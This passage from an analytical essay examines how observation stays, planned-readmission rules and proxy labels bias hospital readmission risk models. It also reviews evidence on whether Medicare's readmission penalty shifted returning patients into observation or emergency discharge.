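It is hard to say how often real patients differ this much. In Kaiser's data for 2015 to 2017, 12.6% of stays led to a non-elective return of either kind and 10.3% led to an inpatient one, so the average value of a was roughly 0.82. The ranking depends on how far individual patients are from that average, which these totals don't show.

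### How well the rule for planned returns matches the charts

The evidence on u is better, because the developers of CMS's algorithm checked the algorithm against medical charts. In *Development and Validation of an Algorithm to Identify Planned Readmissions*, Horwitz, Grady and colleagues had nurses and doctors review 634 readmissions from 2011 and 2012 at seven hospitals and decide whether each was planned. The researchers then compared these decisions with the output of version 2.1 of the algorithm, weighting the results to match national data.

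In total the two methods nearly agree. The algorithm classed 7.8% of readmissions as planned, and the charts gave 8.9%. But they often disagreed about which readmissions those were:

| Measure | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned returns that the algorithm recognized | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Unplanned returns that it recognized | 95.9% | 96.5% |
| Returns it called planned that were planned | 51.6% | 58.7% |
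| Returns it called unplanned that were unplanned | 94.7% | 94.5% |

The figures for version 3.0 are probably slightly too favorable, since the team measured the improvement on the same charts it had used to choose the changes. CMS has since moved to version 4.0. The charts are also an imperfect standard. Two reviewers usually agreed, but they disagreed about amputations and the cleaning of infected wounds, even though these nearly always followed an acute worsening of a chronic condition.

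The errors matter little for comparing hospitals. Horwitz and colleagues estimate that restoring the unplanned returns that version 2.1 wrongly discarded would raise the overall readmission rate by 0.6 percentage points, and that removing the planned returns it wrongly kept would lower the rate by 0.8. A perfect algorithm would therefore lower the reported rate by only about 0.2 points.

These labeling errors matter more for a predictor, because it learns from individual patients. Each error gives a patient's record the wrong label, and the errors are concentrated in certain procedures. Among returns classified as planned that included a diagnostic cardiac catheterization (a test in which doctors thread a tube into the heart), only 11 of 44 were planned according to the patients' charts. For pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the figure was 8 of 24. Nationally, these were the two most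 common procedures behind a "planned" classification. A patient who comes back in an emergency and has a catheterization can therefore get a label of 0, meaning no counted readmission, unless the main diagnosis is on the list of acute conditions. A model trained on such labels may underestimate the risk of some heart patients, who are among the patients the penalty is meant to cover.

The developers deliberately tried to keep as many planned returns as possible out of the count, because hospitals would be judged on it. When outside experts thought a procedure was planned about as often as not, the developers put it on the list of potentially planned procedures. That is a reasonable way to be fair to hospitals, but it discards acute returns that a hospital looking for patients in trouble would want to keep.

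On average, though, u is about 0.96, while Kaiser's rough figure for a is 0.82, so observation billing probably removes more acute returns from the label than the rule for planned returns does.

### Use of care and need for care

Even a label that recorded every acute return would measure hospital use rather than health. The 2022 review *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* uses "label bias" to mean training a model on a biased proxy instead of the ideal target. One of the 11 questions in its checklist is whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' health outcomes or needs.

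The reviewers applied the checklist to four common readmission predictors: LACE, HOSPITAL (a score from Boston), HATRIX, and the readmission model in Johns Hopkins ACG, a commercial system. They had concerns about the target of all four because each predicts use of care rather than need for it. Whether a sick person ends up in a hospital also depends on insurance, access, willingness to seek care, and the resources of local hospitals. Someone who gets worse at home but avoids the hospital because of the cost gets the same label as someone who recovers.

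The reviewers made this qualitative judgment from published descriptions and did not measure how far any of the scores departs from need. They also describe two of the targets too coarsely. LACE predicts deaths as well as readmissions, so a death at home counts as an event. HOSPITAL predicts only potentially avoidable readmissions (Donzé, Aujesky and colleagues, *Potentially avoidable 30-day hospital readmissions in medical patients*, 2013). Its developers used a computer algorithm to exclude returns that were planned or arose from unforeseen new problems (I.M. Matters, *Score can predict readmission risk*, 2013).

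HOSPITAL's label is closer than Medicare's to the readmissions a hospital can prevent, but it is harder to verify. Horwitz and colleagues did not try to identify avoidable readmissions, because even experts who read the charts cannot do so reliably.

Adding inputs may not improve a model's predictions, and can make them worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that, under certain assumptions, dropping an input improves predictions of the true outcome if, after accounting for the other inputs, its correlations with the label and with the true outcome have opposite signs. They also tested this on data from a case in which health systems used predicted medical costs to choose patients for extra care. They compared two models trained to predict future costs, one with 150 inputs, including past costs and demographics,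 and the other with 128, all about current health. At every program size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases.

A similar thing could happen with readmissions. Imagine two patients with three past inpatient admissions each, one from a hospital that admits readily and one from a hospital that prefers observation. The second patient probably had to be sicker to accumulate three admissions, but the first is more likely to have a counted readmission next time because of where they go for care. Telling the model which hospital each patient uses would then improve its predictions of the label while ranking the sicker patient lower. Billing status depends on the hospital and the complaint; if it were random noise, extra inputs would help as usual. The number of past admissions is also a product of billing. Mullainathan and Obermeyer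 (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, make the general point that health data measure both the inputs and the outcome imperfectly, so a model can reproduce existing errors and even magnify them.

### Predicting what would happen without help

Better records would not remove the mismatch that Tal (2023) calls target specification bias. In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal argues that doctors usually want to know what would happen to a patient under some standard treatment, whereas labels record what happened under the treatment the patient actually got.

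The main example is a 1990s project to decide which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed. A neural network predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.86. A second program, which learned readable rules from the same data, learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Patients with asthma did die less often, because doctors sent many of them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, they would have lost the care that kept them alive.

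The same could happen to a readmission predictor. Suppose a hospital has long sent nurses to visit its frailest heart failure patients at home, and the visits work, so few of these patients are readmitted. A model trained on the hospital's records will give them low scores. If the hospital then reserves its visits for patients with high scores, the frailest patients will lose them. Counting observation stays and deaths in the label would not fix this, because the labels were already correct.

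Tal distinguishes this problem from "proxy bias", in which the label measures a different kind of thing from the target, such as cost instead of illness. Proxy bias is close to what the checklist calls label bias, and a better label can fix it. Whether a label is biased in Tal's sense depends on what the hospital wants the score for. A manager who wants to know how many beds returning patients will fill next month needs to predict how many will return given the care they actually get, including home visits.

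Developers sometimes use a label that they know doesn't fit their purpose. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues examined ten papers from 2023 and 2024 that presented tools for using the text of health records in clinical decisions. In three of them, the tool predicted something other than what its clinical goal required. All three teams knew about the mismatch, but a suitable dataset would have taken too much time and money to obtain, so they continued with a goal that the data they had could support, such as saving staff time.

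One tool was meant to catch depression that doctors were missing in cancer patients, but its training data labeled patients whose depression had been missed as not depressed. Data on counted readmissions similarly label acutely ill patients kept under observation as not readmitted. Another tool was meant to find the best treatment for back pain but learned which treatment patients had been referred to, and the paper's abstract still described it as suggesting "optimal treatments". Ten papers are too few to show how common the problem is, but developers of readmission models face similar pressures. Most counted returns to only one institution because those were the records they had.

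### When a poor proxy still ranks patients well

However, a hospital that can help only some of its patients needs to rank them by risk, and a label can understate everyone's risk without changing their order. If the hospital admitted 75% of returning patients regardless of their condition, every score would be 25% too low, but the ranking would be the same.

Menon and colleagues give a formula for how much accuracy a model loses by training on such a label. Suppose 20% of patients have an acute return, 15% have a counted one, and the uncounted quarter of returns is spread evenly. The model's shortfall from the best possible AUC is then only about 6% larger for acute returns than for counted readmissions. That increase is negligible, given that the hospital already has the data.

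Patients stay in the right order even if the missing returns are spread unevenly, as long as a × u does not fall as r rises, because the product r × a × u then rises with r. This condition is plausible for many patients, since the sickest are more likely to come back and more likely to need inpatient admission when they do. But it is not guaranteed to hold, and Menon and colleagues show that the order can change when errors in the label have no fixed relationship to the true risk. This can happen with patient B, who often comes back with a complaint that the hospital can handle under observation.

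Evidence that readmission scores track more than readmissions is limited. Heppleston, Fry and colleagues (2020) found in *LACE index predicts age-specific unplanned readmissions and mortality after hospital discharge* that LACE also predicts deaths. This is reassuring about LACE, but LACE was built to predict deaths, so the finding is weak evidence about a model trained on readmissions alone.

The model is much more likely to misorder patients with similar risks than those with very different risks. To rank a patient with a 5% chance of returning above one with a 40% chance, the label would have to capture the first patient's returns more than eight times as often, which seems unlikely from billing alone. Near the cutoff for extra help, the order of patients with similar risks determines who gets it.

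Duke's cutoff for a red score was 21. If the scores are treated as percentages, a patient with a 25% chance of returning and an 80% chance of being admitted on return scores 20, which is yellow. A patient with a 23% chance of returning and a 95% chance of being admitted scores about 22, which is red, even though that patient is less likely to return. A score trained on counted readmissions is therefore fairly safe for telling very high risks from very low ones, but least reliable for comparing patients whose risks are similar.

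### Does the penalty set the target?

Most readmission predictors estimate the raw risk of readmission for a much wider group of adults than the penalty covers. The penalty depends on how far a hospital's readmissions exceed those of its peers after adjustment for risk, and it counts only Medicare patients with the target conditions. Hospitals have therefore not trained their models to minimize the penalty, even where the label copies Medicare's definition of a readmission.

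The models predict readmissions as Medicare defines them, but they are not designed to reduce the penalty. Preventing the readmission of a 45-year-old with private insurance and a red score after gallbladder surgery would not reduce the penalty. Preventing the readmission of a 70-year-old on Medicare with heart failure and a yellow score might save the hospital thousands of dollars. A model built to reduce the penalty would have to rank the second patient higher, and would also need to estimate how far each patient's risk would fall with help.

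The training loss depends only on how well the model's predictions match the labels, not on money. In Epic's formula, missing a return to the hospital after a skin infection adds as much to the loss as missing one after heart failure, if the model gave both patients the same probability.

Duke set the cutoff to match the number of patients its staff could help. If the scores are accurate, this cutoff captures as many future counted readmissions as possible in a group the staff can handle. Duke could have changed the cutoff without retraining the model, and a hospital with half the staff would have set it higher.

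A hospital's finances depend on the penalty, the payment for the second stay, and the cost of every extra day in bed. These can conflict because Medicare's fixed payment per case gives hospitals a reason to discharge patients early, while keeping a patient another day may prevent a return.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues for separating predictions, decisions and outcomes in this way. It notes that some deployed systems fail to improve people's outcomes even though their models predict well. A higher AUC at Duke would not show that the right patients got help or that the hospital saved money.

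Pressure from Medicare's penalties drove the early training and use of the score at Duke. For *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool*, Sperber, Haas and colleagues (2026) held three workshops there with case managers, therapists and resident doctors, and built a simulation from their accounts. Use of the score later declined as staff left, COVID-19 took priority and case managers made the warning signs part of their routine. Many staff no longer knew the score existed. Participants also found it hard to tell whether using it prevented readmissions, whereas they could see the length of a stay directly.

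In the simulation, interest faded as readmission rates approached Medicare's goals. This may not happen in real hospitals, because the penalty has no fixed goal and compares each hospital with peers that may also be improving. The workshops are better evidence, though they record what small groups of staff at one hospital remembered and believed. In these accounts, the penalty affected how much attention people paid to the score, but not the outcome that Epic had trained it to predict.

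The penalty could still affect the models indirectly by changing the records they are trained on. If it led hospitals to keep more returning patients under observation instead of admitting them, a smaller share of returns would count as readmissions. A model trained on the newer records would then give lower scores to patients who were just as likely to come back as before.

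## Did the penalty move returning patients into observation stays?

It is well documented that part of Medicare's recorded fall in readmissions after 2010 came from hospitals keeping returning patients under observation instead of admitting them. Whether the penalty caused this is disputed, because Medicare's payment auditors were pushing hospitals toward observation in the same years. The change in billing alters a predictor's labels whatever its cause, but the cause matters for judging whether hospitals will shift patients again when CMS changes the penalty.

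### How much of the fall observation explains

In *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022) counted readmissions again in a 20% sample of traditional Medicare claims, covering 8.9 million hospital stays. They compared a baseline before the Affordable Care Act with October 2012 to December 2015, when the penalty was in force. Their target conditions were heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, the three the penalty originally covered.

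They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group exposed to a policy with the change in an unexposed group. The comparison group consisted of conditions outside the program whose readmission rates had moved in parallel with those of the target conditions before 2010. The table gives the changes in adjusted 30-day rates, in percentage points, under three ways of counting.

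| What counts | Target conditions | Other conditions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient returns after inpatient stays (Medicare's definition) | −1.48 | −1.13 | −0.35 |
| Inpatient or observation returns after inpatient stays | −0.72 | −0.42 | −0.31 |
| Inpatient or observation stays, both as first stays and as returns | −0.66 | −0.76 | +0.10 |

Under Medicare's definition, readmissions for target conditions fell by 1.48 points, 0.35 points more than for other conditions. When observation stays are fully counted, the decline is 0.66 points, no larger than for other conditions.

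The middle row comes from a secondary analysis, which Sabbatini and colleagues describe as giving similar findings to the full count. That is true of the fall for target conditions, but not of the difference between target and other conditions. Counting observation stays as returns halves the fall for target conditions and reduces the fall for other conditions by a similar amount, so the difference barely changes. That difference disappears only when observation stays also count as first stays.

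The published 95% confidence interval for the estimated difference of −0.31 is −0.54 to −0.79, which looks like a misprint because it doesn't contain the estimate. If the correct interval is roughly symmetrical, like the others in the paper, its upper end is about −0.08, and the difference is distinguishable from zero.

Subtracting the middle row from the top one shows how many returns moved out of Medicare's count. Returns with only an observation stay rose by about 0.76 points for target conditions and 0.71 points for other conditions. The chance that the hospital bills an acute return as inpatient care, called a in the previous section, fell from about 0.94 to 0.91 for target conditions and from 0.94 to 0.90 for other conditions.

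Part of the fall in the combined rate comes from a change in the mix of first stays. Among the other conditions, observation grew from 14.1% to 21.3% of first stays. Observation patients come back less often than inpatients (about 14% against 19%), so their growing share lowered the combined rate, accounting for roughly 0.4 of the 0.76-point fall in the bottom row. For target conditions, observation grew only from 2.3% to 4.4% of first stays, which lowered the combined rate by less than 0.1 points.

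The case for using the bottom row therefore depends on who the extra observation patients were. If hospitals would have admitted them in the earlier years, leaving them out removes mild cases from the later years and hides a real fall in returns. If emergency departments would have sent them home, counting them adds mild cases of a kind that the earlier years don't include.

National totals support the first explanation. MedPAC's *Mandated report* (2018) found that initial admissions fell from 316 to 262 per 1,000 beneficiaries between 2010 and 2016, while observation stays rose from 30 to 49, so the drop in admissions could more than account for the added observation stays. An earlier analysis by Sabbatini and Wright, as reported by Healthcare Dive, found that the readmission rate rose from 10.9% to 14.8% after observation stays and fell from 17.8% to 15.5% after inpatient stays, which is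 consistent with sicker patients shifting into observation.

The change of mix may not be the full explanation, however. Sabbatini and colleagues got nearly identical results with a narrower comparison group, in which observation made up less than 10% of stays, so the mix should have mattered much less.

MedPAC's estimate of the distortion is somewhat lower. Between 2010 and 2016, adjusted readmission rates for target conditions fell by 2.8 percentage points, or by 1.7 points with observation stays included. Observation stays thus offset about two-fifths of the fall, although MedPAC describes this in its summary as "only a small share". MedPAC counted only observation stays of eight hours or more, included COPD and joint replacement, and adjusted for risk differently. In an earlier analysis covering 2011 to 2013, MedPAC put the share at 20% to 25%.

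### Which returns go missing

The estimate given earlier, that the penalty misses 18% of returns for target conditions, comes from Sheehy, Kaiksow and colleagues (2021), in *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program and Observation Hospitalizations*. They used all traditional Medicare claims from January to November 2014 and found 188,430 pairs of stays within 30 days in which at least one stay was under observation:

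- In 53% of the pairs, the patient was first an inpatient and then returned under observation.
- In 34%, the patient was first under observation and then returned as an inpatient.
- In 13%, both stays were under observation.

In a training set that follows the penalty's definition, a patient who returns under observation after an inpatient stay has a label of 0, while a patient whose first stay was under observation does not appear. Nearly half of these pairs are therefore missing from the data and have no label for a developer to correct.

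The 18% only approximates the share missing from the official measure, because Sheehy and colleagues probably included stays in which the condition was a secondary diagnosis. They counted 3.8 million first stays for four target conditions in 11 months. *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues, 2016) counted 0.93 million in a full year for three of the four. The fourth, COPD, cannot plausibly explain a gap of that size.

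### Did observation grow faster for target conditions?

If hospitals were using observation stays to avoid the penalty, those stays should have grown faster among patients whose return could cost the hospital money. Zuckerman and colleagues, who worked at the federal department that oversees CMS, tested this on returns within 30 days of an inpatient stay at 3,387 hospitals from October 2007 to May 2015.

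| Adjusted 30-day rate, first year to last | Target conditions | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Readmitted as an inpatient | 21.5% to 17.8% | 15.3% to 13.1% |
| Returned under observation | 2.6% to 4.7% | 2.5% to 4.2% |

Observation returns rose by 2.1 points for target conditions and by 1.7 points for the others. If the penalty had no effect on the other conditions, it could account for about 0.4 points of the rise for target conditions, or about a fifth.

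The timing of this extra growth is what one would expect if some hospitals responded to the penalty. Before the Affordable Care Act, observation returns were rising by about 0.02 points a month in both groups. After the penalties began in October 2012, the rise sped up to 0.033 points a month for target conditions but stayed close to its old pace, at 0.023, for other conditions. Zuckerman and colleagues concluded that observation did not account in any important way for the fall in readmissions. That is fair as a judgment of size, since 0.4 points is only about a ninth of the 3.7-point fall.

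They also checked whether the hospitals with the largest falls in readmissions had the largest rises in observation, and found almost no relationship (a correlation of −0.03). This test is weak, partly because it covers April 2010 to October 2012 and so ends as the penalties begin. The average hospital also had only about 25 stays a month for target conditions and, at these rates, less than one observation return a month. If the comparison was between the first and last months, as the description suggests, random variation would hide most real differences between hospitals. MedPAC found a stronger but still small correlation of −0.11 in its own data.

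Woolhandler, Himmelstein and colleagues (2016), in an exchange of letters titled *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, compared a 3.7 percentage point fall in readmissions with a 2.1 point rise in observation stays among returning patients. If every additional observation stay replaced a readmission, the shift would explain 57% of the fall, which is the most it could explain. This comparison does not show that the penalty caused the rise in observation stays, since they rose by nearly as much for conditions without a penalty.

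Congress asked MedPAC to investigate this question in 2016. MedPAC mainly argued that observation stays grew just as much among people with no recent hospital stay, for whom hospitals had no readmission to avoid. From 2011 to 2013, observation stays of 24 hours or more grew by 22.2% among recently discharged patients and by 22.1% per beneficiary overall. This similar growth is good evidence of a common cause.

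Over the longer period the argument is shakier. MedPAC reports that the share of discharges followed by observation rose by about one percentage point between 2010 and 2016, while observation stays per beneficiary rose by 1.9 points, and concludes that growth was faster among people who had not been admitted. But the two figures started from very different levels. The first went from 0.7% to 1.6%, more than doubling, while the second rose by 63%. In proportional terms, observation grew faster after discharge than elsewhere. (The two series may not use the same minimum length of stay.)

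MedPAC also found that observation stays after discharge grew almost equally for target and other conditions, by 1.0 and 0.9 points according to its chart. Its table implies a wider gap, with increases of about 1.1 and 0.7 points, possibly because the table counts patients and the chart counts events.

### The 2023 study and the problem of scale

The latest national study is *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* (2023), by Brad Wright and five colleagues, all of whom also worked on the 2022 paper by Sabbatini. They measured the share of 7.2 million stays that hospitals billed as observation, counting both first and return stays. To keep the comparison fair, they included only other conditions that hospitals mostly treat as inpatient care.

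After the penalties began, the use of observation stays grew by 0.02 points a month more for the three original target conditions than for the others (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.04). Wright and colleagues judge this too small to matter. Hospitals that paid penalties behaved no differently from those that didn't.

An extra 0.02 points a month would add up to about half a point over the two years of follow-up. The averages for the whole period show a smaller difference. Observation rose from 2.15% to 3.95% of stays for target conditions and from 4.16% to 5.83% for the others, so it rose 0.13 points more for target conditions. Both figures are small compared with the overall growth in observation, but not obviously small compared with the 0.35-point effect on readmissions that Sabbatini and colleagues estimated under Medicare's definition, though the observation and readmission percentages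 have different denominators.

The result also depends on measuring growth in percentage points. The observation rate grew by 84% for target conditions and by 40% for the others. If the rate for target conditions had also grown by 40%, it would have reached about 3.0%, and the extra rise would be 0.9 points, or half of the total rise. Neither scale is clearly correct. An auditor who challenges a fixed share of short inpatient stays might add similar points to both groups, while a general change in how doctors use observation might multiply both rates by a similar factor.

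Zuckerman's comparison avoids this difficulty because the two groups started from almost the same level, 2.6% and 2.5%. The extra growth is 0.4 points on one scale and 0.3 on the other. The comparison also covers only returns, where the incentive applies. Wright's measure includes a much larger number of first stays, which would dilute a response confined to returns. Zuckerman's comparison is therefore probably the better guide to the size of any response.

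Wright and colleagues analyzed COPD separately because it joined the program later. The extra growth was 0.04 points a month, twice the figure for the original conditions, but the confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.10. That range includes both no effect and an extra 2.4 points over two years, so the result is weak evidence either way. They also left out 96 hospitals with unusually high observation use, which made the estimates more stable but may have removed some of the hospitals most likely to be shifting patients.

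### How both papers can be right

The 2022 and 2023 papers can both be right because they measured different things. One found that the penalty's apparent benefit disappears once observation stays are counted, and the other found that the penalty barely affected the use of observation. Suppose a hospital fears an audit and starts keeping more patients under observation instead of admitting them, whatever their condition. Its readmission count falls for every condition, although just as many patients return. A study of that count would find a large distortion, but a study comparing the conditions the penalty targets with other conditions would find no effect of the penalty.

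The rises of 0.76 and 0.71 points in Sabbatini's data roughly fit this pattern. *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective*, a commentary on Wright's paper, takes a similar view, attributing the distortion to hospitals using observation appropriately under Medicare's rules, which keep expanding what counts as outpatient care.

*The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2021), an editorial in the Journal of Hospital Medicine, suggests that "intentional and increasing use" of observation may have made the program look more effective than it was. The study it introduces, by Sheehy and colleagues, measured how many returns go uncounted in a single year but did not test why.

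If the penalty led a hospital to favor observation stays in general, their use would also rise for conditions the penalty does not target, and a comparison between target and other conditions would show little difference. Wright and colleagues answer that readmissions fell less for the other conditions, which suggests that hospitals concentrated on the target ones. This is only partly convincing, because the target conditions started with higher readmission rates and so had further to fall.

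Sabbatini and colleagues also compared hospitals under the penalty with exempt ones. Readmissions for target conditions fell by about half a point more at the exempt hospitals, whether or not observation stays were counted, which makes it harder to credit the penalty with the fall. However, MedPAC considers the small rural hospitals among the exempt group a poor comparison. Medicare pays them according to their costs, auditors had little reason to target them, and most can use the same bed for acute and post-acute care, so a patient can be discharged and readmitted without changing beds.

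### Day 30 and day 31

Medicare counts a readmission on day 30 but not on day 31. Patients who return on those two days should be nearly identical, so if hospitals use observation to avoid the penalty, its use should drop suddenly after day 30. This test, called regression discontinuity, doesn't require a comparison group of patients with other conditions.

A team at Intermountain Healthcare and Kaiser Permanente applied this test to heart failure twice. In *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, Albritton, Belnap and Savitz (2017) examined the length of 19,815 observation stays at 419 hospitals. They found no overall jump in length at the cutoff. At hospitals without a penalty, stays just before the cutoff were about an hour longer than those just after it, but this difference did not hold up in other statistical models or when they used only the days closest to the cutoff.

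Their later paper, *The Effect Of The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2018), tested whether hospitals used observation at all and again found no overall effect. But at hospitals without a penalty, observation use was 5.4% higher for patients who returned just before the cutoff than for those who returned just after it.

The effect appears only at hospitals without a penalty. Albritton and colleagues had expected this because such hospitals may have a more thorough strategy for reducing readmissions. Another possible reason is that using observation lowers a hospital's readmission count, so the hospitals that do it most are more likely to escape a penalty. In both cases the result would reflect real behavior at some hospitals. It could also be a chance finding, which is more likely when researchers divide their data into subgroups.

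The test can detect only hospitals that choose observation based on how many days have passed since discharge. If a hospital prefers observation for all returning patients, whether they come back on day 12 or day 45, nothing changes at day 31. The lack of an overall jump is therefore good evidence that staff at most hospitals were not counting the days when they chose between observation and admission, but weaker evidence that the penalty had no influence on billing.

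### Auditors and the two-midnight rule

The leading rival explanation is audits by Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractors, private firms that review claims Medicare has already paid. If an auditor decides that inpatient care was not medically necessary for a short stay, Medicare can take back the payment. MedPAC reports that the firms kept 9% to 12.5% of what they recovered, which made high-paying inpatient claims an attractive target.

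The audits expanded nationally at about the time Congress created the penalty. The value of denied claims rose from $60 million in 2010 to $2.1 billion in 2012, according to MedPAC. A hospital could protect itself from denials by billing borderline cases as observation from the start. Over this period, observation stays increased by 14.1% and one-day inpatient stays fell by 9.6%.

Audits explain why observation grew for all conditions, since they did not depend on whether a patient had heart failure or a recent discharge. They also put far more money at stake than the penalty did. Wright and colleagues compare nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments that auditors identified in fiscal 2013 with $521 million in readmission penalties in fiscal 2022. The years don't match, but the penalty has never come close to $3.65 billion. MedPAC puts it at $556 million for fiscal 2018.

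Medicare restricted the audits of short stays, and denials fell to $280 million in 2015. Over the same years, Medicare raised the penalty's cap to 3% and applied the penalty to more conditions. Observation stays rose by about four per 1,000 beneficiaries a year from 2010 to 2013, and by about two from 2013 to 2016. Growth slowed as the audits eased and the penalty tightened, which is rough evidence that the audits had the larger influence. However, observation stays were already rising before either policy began, and they kept rising after the audits eased.

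CMS introduced the two-midnight rule in October 2013, in the middle of this period. Under the rule, a patient should generally be an inpatient if they are likely to need hospital care across at least two midnights, and not otherwise. The rule could move short inpatient stays into observation and long observation stays into inpatient care. Wright and colleagues found no significant change in the trend of observation use around that date. Sheehy and colleagues report that observation stays commonly last longer than two midnights, so hospitals don't follow the rule closely.

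Zuckerman and colleagues attributed the rise in observation stays partly to confusion about the auditors' criteria. Woolhandler and colleagues doubt the audit explanation, replying in a letter that confusion was unlikely to keep growing for years while hospitals gave up billions in payments. That is a reasonable objection to confusion as the cause, but a weaker one to the audits themselves, because a hospital that expects to lose an inpatient payment may choose the smaller, safer payment for observation even if it understands the criteria.

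Hospitals can also now treat or rule out many conditions in less than two days, and Medicare no longer limits payment for some procedures to inpatient care. Observation is common even among children, whom the penalty does not cover. *Trends in Preventable Hospitalization Rates for Children* found that 34.4% of 64,846 hospital stays were under observation, with asthma the most frequent reason.

### What one observation stay is worth to a hospital

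Wright and colleagues also argue that a hospital that systematically used observation stays to avoid the penalty would lose far more money than it saved. Billing a stay as observation can reduce the payment by more than 75%, while the average penalty among hospitals that paid one was $217,000 in fiscal 2018.

This sets the percentage lost on each stay against a hospital's penalty for a whole year, and doesn't show whether reclassifying one more patient would pay. A worked example from MedPAC allows a closer test. A hospital has 100 admissions for a condition with a national readmission rate of 20%, and Medicare pays $10,000 for each. The expected number of readmissions is 20, but the hospital has 24, which smoothing reduces to 22. The penalty is then

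2 excess readmissions × $10,000 ÷ 0.20 = $100,000

The hospital had four more readmissions than expected, so each cost it $25,000. MedPAC estimates that an observation stay costs Medicare about 20% as much as an inpatient stay, or $2,000 here. If the hospital had kept one of those patients under observation instead, it would have given up $8,000 in payment to avoid $25,000 in penalty. At these rates, keeping nine such patients a year under observation throughout the measurement period would be enough to remove a $217,000 penalty, and would cost the hospital $72,000 a year in lost payments.

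An audit changes the calculation further, because the inpatient payment is no longer certain. Let d be the chance that an auditor denies it, and assume that the hospital then loses all of it:

gain from observation = penalty avoided + observation payment − (1 − d) × inpatient payment

| Situation | Penalty avoided | Observation payment | Expected inpatient payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty applies, no risk of denial | $25,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $17,000 |
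| No penalty at stake, no risk of denial | $0 | $2,000 | $10,000 | −$8,000 |
| No penalty at stake, 50% risk of denial | $0 | $2,000 | $5,000 | −$3,000 |
| No penalty at stake, 90% risk of denial | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Observation pays better even without a penalty when the risk of denial is above 80%. Wright's argument works for a hospital that has a solid case for admission and is either safely below the penalty threshold or well past the cap, but it fails for a hospital in between.

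The hospital does not know in advance whether the penalty will apply, but in MedPAC's example a 32% chance is enough to make observation worth the lost $8,000. A small hospital could still lose money, because smoothing might remove more than 84% of the change there instead of half.

The incentive is also much stronger for returns than for first stays. Keeping a returning patient under observation removes one readmission without changing the expected number. Keeping a new patient under observation removes that patient from both the ratio's numerator and its denominator, so on average the hospital gains very little and still loses most of the payment. The financial argument therefore holds for first stays, which make up most of Wright's data.

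The response in the claims data is perhaps surprisingly small, given that some hospitals could have profited from moving returning patients into observation. One plausible reason is that the doctor who writes the order never sees the penalty, whereas a hospital's billing staff review borderline admissions with audits in mind. Another is that audits can cover any short inpatient stay, while the penalty affects only the minority of patients who return within 30 days of a stay for a target condition. Even a strong incentive that applies to so few patients can change some hospitals' counts without adding much to the national growth in observation stays.

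### Medicare Advantage

The national trend studies described above all use claims from traditional Medicare, which now covers a minority of beneficiaries. The share in Medicare Advantage rose from 19% in 2007 to 54% in 2024, according to *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries*. Newer research has mostly measured returns that the penalty does not count, rather than their causes. For example, *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues, 2025) examined how much observation and emergency visits add to returns for target conditions over several years. This design cannot show whether the penalty caused those visits.

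Reclassifying a readmission as an observation stay looked unprofitable mainly because the hospital would lose the inpatient payment. Traditional Medicare pays for a readmission as a new case, but most Medicare Advantage plans do not, according to the 2023 commentary on Wright's paper. A hospital that keeps a returning patient from one of those plans under observation therefore gives up little or no inpatient payment. This matters now that Medicare Advantage patients' readmissions count toward the penalty.

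Avoiding each readmission will probably be worth less to the hospital at the same time. Adding Medicare Advantage patients raises a hospital's expected number of readmissions, so one fewer return lowers the ratio by less. If the expected number doubles, the $25,000 in MedPAC's example becomes about $12,500. The hospital still clearly gains if the patient's plan would pay nothing for the readmission. However, the plan may not let the hospital choose the patient's status, since Medicare Advantage plans often require prior approval for care and have their own reasons to prefer the cheaper status.

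CMS finalized the rule after the discharges that determine the fiscal 2027 penalties, so any response would first appear in later discharges. A study would need both the plans' records of observation stays and traditional Medicare claims to find it.

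## What else changed: emergency visits, diagnosis coding and deaths?

An emergency department can keep a returning patient out of Medicare's count by treating them and sending them home, without an observation stay. About 89% of unplanned readmissions begin in an emergency department, so even a slight change in how often doctors there admit patients affects the count.

### Patients sent home from the emergency department

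That figure comes from *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department* (Hsuan, Carr and colleagues, 2020), which tested whether doctors became less likely to readmit patients once the penalty began. The researchers used records of 9.9 million hospital stays by Medicare patients aged 65 and over in California, Florida and New York from 2010 to 2014. About 1.9 million of these patients came to an emergency department within 30 days. The researchers compared patients whose first stay was for heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia with those whose first stay was for anything else. The table shows how often hospitals admitted the first group, by the reason for the emergency visit.

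| Reason for the emergency visit | Before October 2012 | After | Change relative to other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reason | 65.8% | 64.8% | −0.9 points |
| Heart failure | 89.6% | 88.7% | −1.2 points |
| Sepsis, heart attack or stroke | 96.3% | 96.3% | −0.1 points (not significant) |
| Complaints with variable admission rates, such as chest pain | 55.4% | 55.5% | −0.9 points (not significant) |

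The paper's summary gives relative decreases of 1.4% overall and 1.2% for conditions that usually need admission (the two middle rows combined). In percentage points, the decreases are 0.9 and 1.1.

About 26% of the target patients came to an emergency department within 30 days, so a 0.9-point drop in the readmission rate among them removes roughly 0.24 readmissions per 100 discharges. That is small but not trivial next to the 0.35-point effect that Sabbatini and colleagues estimated for the penalty under Medicare's definition.

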